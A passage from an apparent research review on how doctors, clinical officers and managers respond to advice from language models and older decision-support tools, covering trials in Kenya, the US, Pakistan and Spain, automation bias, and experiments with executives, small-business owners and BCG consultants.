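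At first the warnings made hardly any difference. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, although Penda checked the warnings and found that most were sound. The warnings had little effect partly because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once and red warnings did not appear reliably. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had left to collect the medicine, when it was too late to change the prescription.

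Penda rewrote the code so that replies arrived in under three seconds on average, and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. From March 2025 it also had respected colleagues promote the tool, and sent each clinician a comparison of their left-in-red rate with their peers'. The rate then fell to 20% in the group that saw warnings and stayed at 40% in the other group. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so a more eloquent or capable model can't explain the change. But Penda also adjusted its instructions to the model in the first month, and made so many other changes that nobody can tell which mattered most.

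Among the clinicians who left the most visits in red, however, the rate rose again towards the end of the study. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had stopped paying attention to the tool.

In the group with the tool, the share of visits that started in red fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians had learned what would trigger a red warning. Override rates don't measure this effect, because a clinician who has learned to follow the advice no longer receives the alert.

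One weakness of the left-in-red rate is that the same model was used to give the warning and to judge whether the clinician had resolved it. It had access only to the notes, so a clinician could turn a red signal green by writing a fuller note without treating the patient any differently.

### Fewer errors in 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues had 108 outside physicians rate the notes from a sample of 5,666 of the study's 39,849 visits. The raters did not know which clinicians had used the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with warnings, during the first month and after the coaching began.

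| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began | Visits needed to avoid one error, after coaching began |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% | 13.9 |

The first-month reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance. They were two to three times as large after Penda fixed and promoted the tool, which supports the delivery view. However, the uncertainty ranges for the two periods overlap, which weakens the evidence for that increase.

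Avoiding one diagnostic error in 18.1 visits lowers the error rate by about 5.5 percentage points, and the equivalent drop for treatment errors was 7.2 points. In the older trials that Kwan and colleagues combined, decision support raised the share of patients who received recommended care by an average of 5.8 points. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the language model's advice had a much larger effect where it applied. Penda's tool is more of an advance in its range. It achieved its result across nearly all the problems that patients bring to a clinic, whereas many of the older systems dealt with a single condition or type of order.

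OpenAI funded the study, employed several of its authors, helped analyse it, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. The physicians were not told which group each visit came from, which limits how much OpenAI's involvement could have biased the ratings, but they often disagreed about whether a note contained an error.

The raters also assessed notes rather than patients. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the apparent improvement in care may be better record-keeping. When GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rated the visits, the estimated reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% instead of 12.7%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians, who had been getting feedback from a similar model, learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

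The warnings took time to deal with. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Among the patients Penda reached eight days later, 3.8% of those in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to patients in a trial that ran in Penda's clinics from April to July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the GPT-4o warnings and followed their patients for 14 days. A treatment failure meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more specialized care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis.

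Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 favours the tool. The raw percentages may point the other way because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without it. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw percentages would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

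The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. That was ambitious, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Expert reviewers found better diagnoses, treatment plans and notes in the records of the group with the tool, so the trial repeated the earlier pattern of better records without a measurable benefit to patients.

The clinicians in the trial also had less reason to follow the warnings, because the researchers added no incentives or enforcement to promote the tool, whereas Penda had earlier coached clinicians and ranked them against their peers. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used the tool during the earlier rollout, which ended only four days before the trial began, and remembered what they had learned from it. Either factor would make the tool look less effective.

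The tool had no detectable effect on how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever: 76% of feverish patients received them with the tool and 79% without it. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this habit may be too ingrained to change easily, though they had only 315 feverish patients to compare. Across all patients, spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per visit, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model.

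The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

### A thousand red warnings

As part of the trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which GPT-4o had issued a red warning. They considered the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

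Whether the language model influenced clinicians more than drug alerts do depends on how partly followed advice is counted. Override rates for drug alerts averaged 79.8% in O'Sullivan and colleagues' analysis. If only complete refusal counts as an override, clinicians overrode 23.2% of the model's red warnings, and the model looks far more influential than a drug alert. If anything short of full compliance counts, they overrode 80.5%, and the model looks about as influential as a drug alert.

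Even if researchers agreed on a definition, studies of red warnings and drug alerts would differ in other ways. Red warnings were the most serious of three grades, while hospital logs of drug alerts include many trivial ones. A drug alert typically questions a drug the doctor has just chosen, but some red warnings concerned missing vital signs, which a clinician could resolve by taking the patient's temperature. Drug-alert studies usually rely on what the doctor clicked, whereas experts judged the Kenyan clinicians' responses from the records.

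The 71.6% figure should also be interpreted carefully, because reviewers in the trial judged every response, whereas those in most drug-alert research judge only the overrides. Clinicians rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed it at least in part. Presumably the reviewers thought many of these clinicians had left out something important.

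The clinicians erred mainly by neglecting good advice. The experts rated only 42 of the 1,000 warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree, which is too few to show how well clinicians would resist bad advice from a model that was often wrong.

### A sepsis alert with and without a language model

American researchers have come closer to changing only the software behind an alert. COMPOSER is an AI model that predicts sepsis four to six hours before its signs become apparent. Two emergency departments in one academic health system used it from December 2022 to July 2024, then switched to a version in which a language model processes the clinical notes when the original prediction is uncertain. The conference abstract *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) compares the two periods but does not name the language model.

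Clinicians selected "no infection suspected" in response to 25% to 30% of alerts before the change and 18% to 22% afterwards, a larger drop than the researchers expected from seasonal patterns and differences in patients. The monthly number of alerts roughly doubled, from about 127 (2,539 over the first 20 months) to about 247 (1,978 over the next eight), so showing fewer alerts does not explain the drop.

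The improvement most likely came from the alerts being right more often. Suppose a patient has a fast heartbeat and a high white blood cell count after breaking a hip. Both could suggest sepsis, but the notes describe a fall and no sign of infection. A language model can use the notes to avoid a false alarm, and a doctor may then trust the remaining alerts more without reading anything the model wrote. The improvement therefore doesn't show that fluent or persuasive wording makes advice more influential.

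It is also unclear how much the doctors' decisions changed. A doctor who stops selecting "no infection suspected" may not have treated the patient for sepsis. The median time to antibiotics fell from 140 minutes to 112, but the drop was not statistically significant. Since this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the departments could also have contributed.

### When doctors stopped using the software

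*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot of SHAKED in the emergency department of a large Israeli referral hospital. SHAKED combines several language models to advise doctors. The evaluation found that the hospital could introduce the system safely, but doctors used it less and less during the pilot.

Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, probably discussing the same pilot, blames exhausted doctors who stopped clicking on an accurate tool. A decline over four weeks suggests that the novelty wore off or that doctors decided the advice wasn't worth the time. If use falls during each shift and recovers the next day, tiredness is a better explanation, and the hospital might help by reducing the number of clicks.

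The hospital seems to have kept using the system. Technion UK (2026) reported in July that Rambam hospital in Haifa had been using it for six months. The system's developers claimed that it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Both claims could be true even if individual doctors rarely read its advice, because the software analyses every patient's data and may help the department in other ways.

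Doctors elsewhere kept using a language model for at least a month. In a pilot described in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, 28 senior hospital physicians could ask a model about their patients' records. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped after trying it. Active users averaged 2.3 conversations a day. However, they used it partly to find information in long records, which is different from getting advice on what to do.

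Reviews of the wider field attribute the difference to how well a tool fits the work. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 studies and found that successful adoption was more consistently associated with integration into patient records, attention to workflow and the involvement of clinicians than with accuracy. Only eight of the studies tested a system live or prospectively, and many of the systems were older prediction models, so the review provides little evidence about chatbots.

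### Rules and language models in the same channel

On the added-weight view, a language model should influence clinicians more than a rule does when both use the same channel. Penda's first month with red warnings counts against a simple version of this view. GPT-4o gave reasons tailored to each patient, in a box meant to stop the clinician from continuing, yet clinicians left about as many problems unresolved as colleagues who saw no warnings. But some warnings didn't appear properly, so the month was partly a test of faulty software.

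The continuity view explains the neglected advice and the unchanged antibiotic habit, but it does not easily explain why, within weeks, clinicians with the tool were leaving half as many visits in red as their colleagues. The delivery view fits that result better. It also fits the rule-based reminders, which may have worked well because they gave clear instructions for common conditions at the right moment. In COMPOSER, the language model itself seems to have improved the alerts by making them more accurate, which suggests an addition to the delivery view.

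A language model can change more decisions than a rule-based alert even if each piece of its advice is less likely to change one. For example, if an alert appears at 10 of every 100 visits and changes the clinician's decision in half of them, it changes 5 decisions. If a language model gives advice at all 100 visits and changes the decision in 15% of them, it changes 15 decisions, three times as many.

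None of these studies separates the effect of the model's wording from the effect of its accuracy and range. A trial using Penda's software could do so. Whenever GPT-4o detected a serious problem, half the clinicians would see a fixed one-line warning and the other half would see the model's own explanation, with the same timing and the same red box. If the second group corrected more of the problems, the difference would be due to the explanation. Adding some deliberately wrong warnings, on simulated patients, would show whether the explanation also made clinicians easier to mislead.

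## Whether doctors can tell good chatbot advice from bad

GPT-4o gave clinicians in Kenya too little bad advice to test whether they would resist it. Researchers can test this directly by deliberately showing doctors wrong advice. They did so with older software long before chatbots existed, and doctors often followed the wrong advice.

### Wrong advice from older software

In the systematic review *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) gathered 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and other fields. They estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. Several studies, including Friedman's 1999 experiment with diagnostic programs, recorded clinicians' answers before and after they consulted a system. In these studies, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases.

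Some of the clearest evidence comes from electrocardiograms (ECGs), traces of the heart's electrical activity. ECG machines have long printed a computer's interpretation next to the trace. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents (doctors in specialist training) heard a short case, read an ECG and chose a treatment. Some also saw a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle. Of these, 30% recommended a procedure to restore blood flow, compared with 10% of those who saw no computer reading. The share who rightly avoided the procedure was about 90% without the reading and 70% with it, so roughly 22% of the right decisions turned wrong.

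The false reading had no detectable effect on how the residents interpreted the ECG. But among those who thought they saw ischaemia, 54% of those given a matching computer reading recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those given no computer reading. The matching reading seems to have made them confident enough to act on their mistake. If the researchers had scored only the interpretations, they would have concluded that the wrong advice was harmless. The experiment used a single ECG, so the exact percentages may not hold for others.

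Doctors also miss such errors in live care. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined the records of 988 Swedish primary care patients whose ECG software had reported one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong about 89 of them. Doctors left the error uncorrected in 36 cases (40%), and 12 patients received blood thinners inappropriately. *Black Box Warning* cites another study in which clinicians accepted false readings of atrial fibrillation a quarter of the time. But doctors do not accept every reading. In *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations*, physicians changed about 30% of 159,630 automated readings.

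The effect was larger in a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The suggestions were categories on a standard rating scale, so fluent prose can't explain why the radiologists followed them.

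### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a similar trial with a chatbot, run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, released in 2024, as well as conventional resources.

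Half the physicians could see ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

Physicians offered error-free advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians offered error-free advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. The training evidently did not fully protect physicians from bad advice, though the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

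The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, and both groups got correct advice on three of them. If the whole difference came from the other three, the physicians lost an average of about 28 points on those.

But some of that loss may not be automation bias, because the trial compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice. Suppose a physician scores 75% alone and 85% with correct advice. If the advice is wrong in half the cases, and the physician spots every error and uses their own judgment instead, the average score is 80%. That is 5 points below the comparison group, even though the physician never followed bad advice. A third group without any advice would have shown how much of the 14-point loss came from following wrong advice and how much from not having correct advice.

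### Errors that the AI made by itself

Researchers who plant an error choose one that matters and sounds plausible, and it may not resemble the errors that models make in practice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, relied on the model's own errors. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, all with difficult conditions. In about half of the consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses. In the rest it produced suggestions in the background and the doctor saw nothing. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.)

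The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 56.9% of the time when they could see it and 40.4% of the time when it was hidden. The doctors often made the same mistakes as the model without seeing its suggestion, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. The difference of about 16 points between the two rates could be due to chance.

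In the published counts, when the suggestion was right, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if they could see it and in 47 of 73 (64%) if they could not. This rise of 18 points is only slightly larger than the rise for wrong suggestions. But doctors already reached most of the right diagnoses alone, which left less room for a rise, so the similar figures do not necessarily mean that doctors could not tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

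| | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who matched it without seeing it | 64% | 40% |
| Doctors who matched it when they saw it | 82% | 57% |
| Share of the remaining doctors who seem to have switched to it | about 50% | about 28% |

By this rough estimate, doctors who would otherwise have disagreed with the assistant were nearly twice as likely to adopt its suggestion when it was right as when it was wrong. So they could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they still adopted more than a quarter of the bad suggestions they would not have reached alone. The true ratio could be quite different because there were so few consultations.

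Overall, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. In the easiest quarter of cases, the assistant seemed to lower accuracy by 7.7 points, which could mean that it distracted doctors from answers they already had. But this figure makes the assistant look worse than it was, because the researchers classified cases as easy if unassisted doctors had done well on them, and some of those doctors will have been lucky.

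*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found hardly any automation bias among 153 primary care physicians asked to diagnose skin conditions from photographs. An image-recognition model suggested a diagnosis for each case, and for some participants GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote an explanation. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their expertise. But before seeing the AI's answer, the physicians had ranked the correct diagnosis first in only 11.5% of cases. With so few correct diagnoses at the start, the experiment can't show whether doctors would abandon one when the AI disagreed.

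Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" physicians, who gave right answers only when the AI was right. Their share was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw an AI diagnosis with a written explanation before making their own than when they saw it afterwards. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu calls this a form of automation bias. The evidence is thin because each version of the experiment had only about 19 physicians, so the difference was roughly four people. The task was also so hard that physicians could fit the definition without deferring to the AI. Each saw two or three wrong AI diagnoses, and at 11.5% accuracy about three-quarters of them would get all of those cases wrong even if they ignored the AI.

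### Good advice that doctors did not use

Doctors can also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

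*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the result sobering for anyone who expects humans and AI to do well together. But some of the gap between the physicians and GPT-4 is probably due to advice that the physicians never saw, rather than advice they saw and rejected. They had to write their own prompts, and about a third had never used generative AI before. A physician who asks a chatbot only a narrow question about one symptom doesn't get the full diagnosis it would give for the whole case.

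The same team got a different result when it tested management, which is deciding what to do once the likely problem is known. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) compared 92 physicians with and without GPT-4. Those with it scored 6.5 points higher, took about two minutes longer per case, and did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Management advice may be easier to accept than a new diagnosis because it often adds something to a plan, such as another test or a conversation with the family, while a new diagnosis requires the doctor to admit that the old one was wrong.

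In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) returned to diagnosis and tried to fix the problem with prompting. They instructed GPT-4 to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. The doctor pasted in the case, and the tool produced its own diagnoses and next steps. It then listed the points on which the two agreed and disagreed, briefly critiqued each diagnosis, and invited the doctor to discuss them. Some of the 70 physicians saw the tool's opinion before forming their own, and the others gave theirs first.

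| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who gave their opinion first | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the tool's opinion first | 85% |
| The tool alone | 87% |

The cases and scoring were the same as in Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, and both the unaided doctors and the model did about as well as before. In the earlier trial, access to GPT-4 closed about one-eighth of the gap between doctors and model. With the new tool, doctors closed more than half of the gap if they gave their opinion first and about four-fifths if the tool did. Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tool's design, as the delivery view would predict. But the participants were also more used to chatbots. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. In addition, the 75% baseline comes from the first answers of doctors who later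 saw the tool's opinion, so a second look at the case may explain some of their improvement.

After seeing the tool's opinion, doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The 8% is within the 6% to 11% range that Goddard and colleagues found for older systems, although a lower rubric score is not quite the same as abandoning a right answer. Doctors sometimes caught the tool's errors. When it described one patient as having a fever, a physician objected that the case did not mention one, and the tool replied that 99.6 °F is not technically a fever.

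The tool was also less independent than its designers had intended. It was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers, but did not always do so. In a sample of cases in which doctors gave their opinion first, the tool's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the tool went first. A doctor who gets their own diagnosis back from the tool may take it for a second opinion, which would make a mistake look better supported than it is.

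Designers face a difficult choice about whether the doctor or the tool should answer first. The tool may repeat the doctor's mistakes if it answers second, but a doctor who sees the tool's answer first has formed no view to check it against. Doctors who saw the tool's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on final diagnoses and next steps, but the tool was usually right. Seeing its opinion first could do more harm when the tool is wrong, and there is some hint of this in Xu and colleagues' results.

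Other research also suggests that doctors neglect good advice. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. It adds that people distrusted algorithms in about three-quarters of studies on the subject, and that highly trained experts distrusted them most.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written in live care by physicians who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient and physicians who did not. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which the researchers consider strong evidence that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote. But the notes would also be similar if the chatbot mostly recommended what physicians do anyway.

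### Automation bias has persisted, but may not have grown

Wrong advice from chatbots seems to mislead doctors about as much as wrong advice from older tools. In the ECG experiment, a false reading raised the share of residents who recommended the procedure by 20 percentage points compared with no advice. In the Spanish simulation, the GPT-4o assistant raised agreement with its wrong suggestions by about 16 points, also compared with no advice.

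The mammogram experiment and the Pakistani trial both compared wrong advice with right advice. With wrong advice, radiologists' accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower, depending on their experience. In Pakistan, the adjusted share of cases in which physicians ranked the right diagnosis first was 18 points lower overall. If the cases with planted errors account for the whole drop, it was about 37 points in those cases. About 30% of the physicians did not consult ChatGPT, so the drop among those who did may have been closer to 50 points.

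These are rough comparisons between different doctors doing different tasks. With only 13 doctors in the Spanish simulation and 44 in the Pakistani trial, they could easily miss a moderate difference in either direction. *Augmentation or erosion* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but identified no study that had tested this directly. The present evidence shows that automation bias persists with chatbots, even among physicians with AI training, but not that chatbots have made it worse.

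The error rates also differ. The Swedish ECG software was wrong about 9% of the patients it flagged, the mammogram suggestions were wrong 24% of the time, and the Pakistani physicians who received flawed advice got it in half of their cases. A doctor who notices one error in six cases may start to check everything, but would have little reason to do so after a hundred correct answers in a row. The planted-error trials may therefore understate how often doctors would miss a rare mistake.

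Written cases could bias the results in either direction. They include all the relevant facts, which suits a language model, and participants risk nothing by trusting it. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and any of these might expose a wrong suggestion. But the doctor may have far less time than the 12 minutes per case the Pakistani physicians had.

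Doctors were rather poor at telling good chatbot advice from bad, as the added-weight view predicts, but they had the same difficulty with a printed ECG reading and a mammogram category, which contained no persuasive writing. The Swedish doctors missed 40% of the software's errors even though they were responsible for real patients, whereas the continuity view predicts that professionals will check what they are accountable for.

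Whether doctors' scores suffer more from trusting bad advice or from ignoring good advice depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If each wrong answer lowers a doctor's score by 28 points, as it may have done in Pakistan, a model that errs in one case in 20 would lower the average by 1.4 points. In Goh and colleagues' diagnosis trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored roughly 14 points lower than GPT-4 alone. By these figures, ignoring good advice would lower average scores about ten times as much as trusting bad advice. But average scores are a poor guide to harm, because one missed heart attack can matter more than many slightly better lists of diagnoses.

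## What chatbot advice does to managers' decisions

Chatbot advice has changed what business people forecast, recommend and do, sometimes for the worse. It is much less clear whether it changed their decisions more than forecasting software or a consultant would have, because the main experiments compared the chatbot with a discussion with colleagues, a business handbook or no help at all.

### Forecasting Nvidia's share price

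Parra-Moyano and colleagues showed about 300 managers and executives a recent price chart for the AI chipmaker Nvidia. Each participant privately forecast the share price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in a small group or to consult ChatGPT alone, and everyone made a second forecast. The version of ChatGPT they used had no live market data.

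In *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while the people in discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. At the end of the month, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, while the discussion groups' were more accurate.

The researchers also concluded that ChatGPT made people overconfident. Their evidence was that more of its users gave forecasts with decimals, such as $141.37 instead of $140. Discussion had the opposite effect. But decimals are a weak sign of confidence, because someone who copies ChatGPT's number or averages it with their own will often end up with decimals without feeling any surer.

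Parra-Moyano and colleagues attribute the optimism partly to ChatGPT's authoritative tone. They also think that ChatGPT probably extended Nvidia's past rise into the future, and that it lacked the unease a person feels when a price climbs so high. In the groups, people heard other opinions and didn't want to look naive, which moderated the extreme forecasts.

It is hard to tell how much of the $5.11 ChatGPT caused, because both groups received advice. If thinking again would by itself have raised forecasts by $3, ChatGPT added only about $2 and the discussions lowered forecasts by about $5.

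The change in the average forecast is also a poor measure of the weight of advice. If two colleagues start at $130 and $150 and both settle on $140, each has moved by $10, but their average is still $140. ChatGPT probably gave many of its users similar answers, which would move their forecasts in the same direction. The discussion groups could therefore have influenced their members at least as much as ChatGPT influenced its users, even though the groups' average forecast changed less.

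The accuracy result is weaker evidence than a sample of 300 would usually provide, because everyone forecast the same stock. If Nvidia had risen more than people expected, the more optimistic group would have looked more accurate.

### Optimism in the advice itself

Language models seem to make optimistic forecasts even when no reader is there to be swayed by their tone. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o the past returns of stocks without naming the companies. In one test, the model ranked ten stocks by how well they would do the following week, in each of 1,283 contests that people had entered on a forecasting website. Stocks that had just done well tended to fall back, but GPT-4o ranked them high, so its rankings were slightly worse than random. The human forecasters had also expected recent trends to continue, but they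 reacted more strongly to losses, while GPT-4o reacted more strongly to recent gains.

In another test, GPT-4o forecast the next month's return in each of 500 cases from ten years of monthly returns. Its forecasts averaged 2.0%, while actual returns averaged 1.38% over the ten years and 1.12% in the following month. It also gave ranges meant to contain the true return 80% of the time, but they did so 69% of the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extended past trends in much the same way when they forecast the whole stock market. The researchers tried several instructions to correct this tendency, and the best reduced it by about 30%.

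An executive who gave some weight to a forecast like these would have become more optimistic even if ChatGPT had supplied only a number. But the usual bias is too small to explain the whole result, since an excess of 0.9 percentage points on a $130 share is little more than a dollar. ChatGPT could have been much more optimistic about Nvidia than about a typical stock because Nvidia's price had risen so steeply, or ChatGPT's tone could have accounted for the rest of the effect.

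Language models also chase demand when they decide how much stock to order, meaning that they order more because the last period was busy. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, tested them on a standard problem in which a seller has to order goods before knowing how many customers will come. The models ordered too little in some conditions and too much in others, as people do, but were more inclined than people to chase demand. The study tested the quality of the advice, but no managers took part, so it doesn't show how much they would follow it. It does suggest that a chatbot is unlikely to correct a planner who reads too much into last month's sales.

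### A business adviser on WhatsApp

The best evidence on how chatbot advice affects real businesses comes from Kenya. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26 years old and had been in business for a year. Half of the owners, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 business adviser any question over WhatsApp, and the other half received a business training guide.

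The researchers instructed the adviser to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions that suited a small Kenyan firm. Its only information about a particular business was what the owner typed. Owners asked, for example, about changing a restaurant's menu, raising healthy chickens and dealing with bankruptcy. About 85% of the owners who had the adviser used it at least once, and they received 24 suggestions on average.

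The adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. However, the researchers had planned in advance to look separately at businesses that started above and below the median. The stronger businesses did about 15% better with the adviser than without it, and the weaker ones about 8% worse. The loss is nearly 10% in the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The evidence is firmer for the loss than for the gain, which could still be due to chance.

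Both groups of owners asked similar questions and got similar answers, so Otis and colleagues think the difference came from which suggestions they acted on. Weaker owners tended to pick generic ones. When describing recent changes to their business, 39% of weaker owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher among those with it. Stronger owners more often described changes that suited their own business. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the team describes an internet café that started renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that began selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

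This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. If the adviser led about one in eight weaker owners to cut prices or buy advertising, and this caused the whole 8% average loss, each of those owners would have lost about two-thirds of their business. Some owners may have cut prices without mentioning it, or those who would have offered discounts anyway may have made them bigger. The researchers also developed this explanation after exploring the data. *Does ChatGPT Really Help Small Businesses?* quotes an earlier version in which they thought the result depended on which tasks the owners chose to get help with.

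There is good evidence that the advice had some influence on what owners did. Owners were 2.8 percentage points more likely to use a word when describing changes to their business if it had appeared in the adviser's answers, even after the researchers accounted for words in the owners' own questions. This result can't be converted into an adherence rate like those for the Indian textile plants, because the researchers compared words instead of counting the suggestions each owner adopted.

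The trial includes one direct comparison with an older source of advice, a training guide. Only one of the 640 owners mentioned the guide when describing changes, whereas owners with the chatbot were 6.3 percentage points more likely than the others to mention working with or learning from an AI. The chatbot was therefore more influential than the guide, but this is a weak test, since the researchers chose the guide as a placebo because business owners rarely use such guides.

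### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the earliest evidence, from a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). Each consultant worked alone, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a short training session. Their results counted towards their bonuses, so they had a reason to be careful.

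About half of the consultants worked on a new shoe, from the first ideas to the marketing. Those who used GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the 18 tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. BCG reports that the more a consultant's final text departed from GPT-4's draft, the lower its quality tended to be. Many consultants would have done better on these tasks if they had relied more on the draft.

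The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of three brands to invest in. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong on its first attempt. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders changed the answer.

| | Right brand | Coherence and persuasiveness (out of 10) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 5.9 | 38 minutes |
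| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.9 | 31 minutes |
| GPT-4 after training | 60.0% | 7.3 | 26 minutes |

Consultants with GPT-4 were wrong more often than those without it, but graders who did not know the right answer found their recommendations more convincing, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who receives such a report can't tell from the quality of its argument whether its author checked the facts.

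The training included a warning against relying on GPT-4 for this kind of problem and an example of it failing. People who received the training did worse than those who didn't. BCG suggests the training may have made them overconfident in their ability to use the tool.

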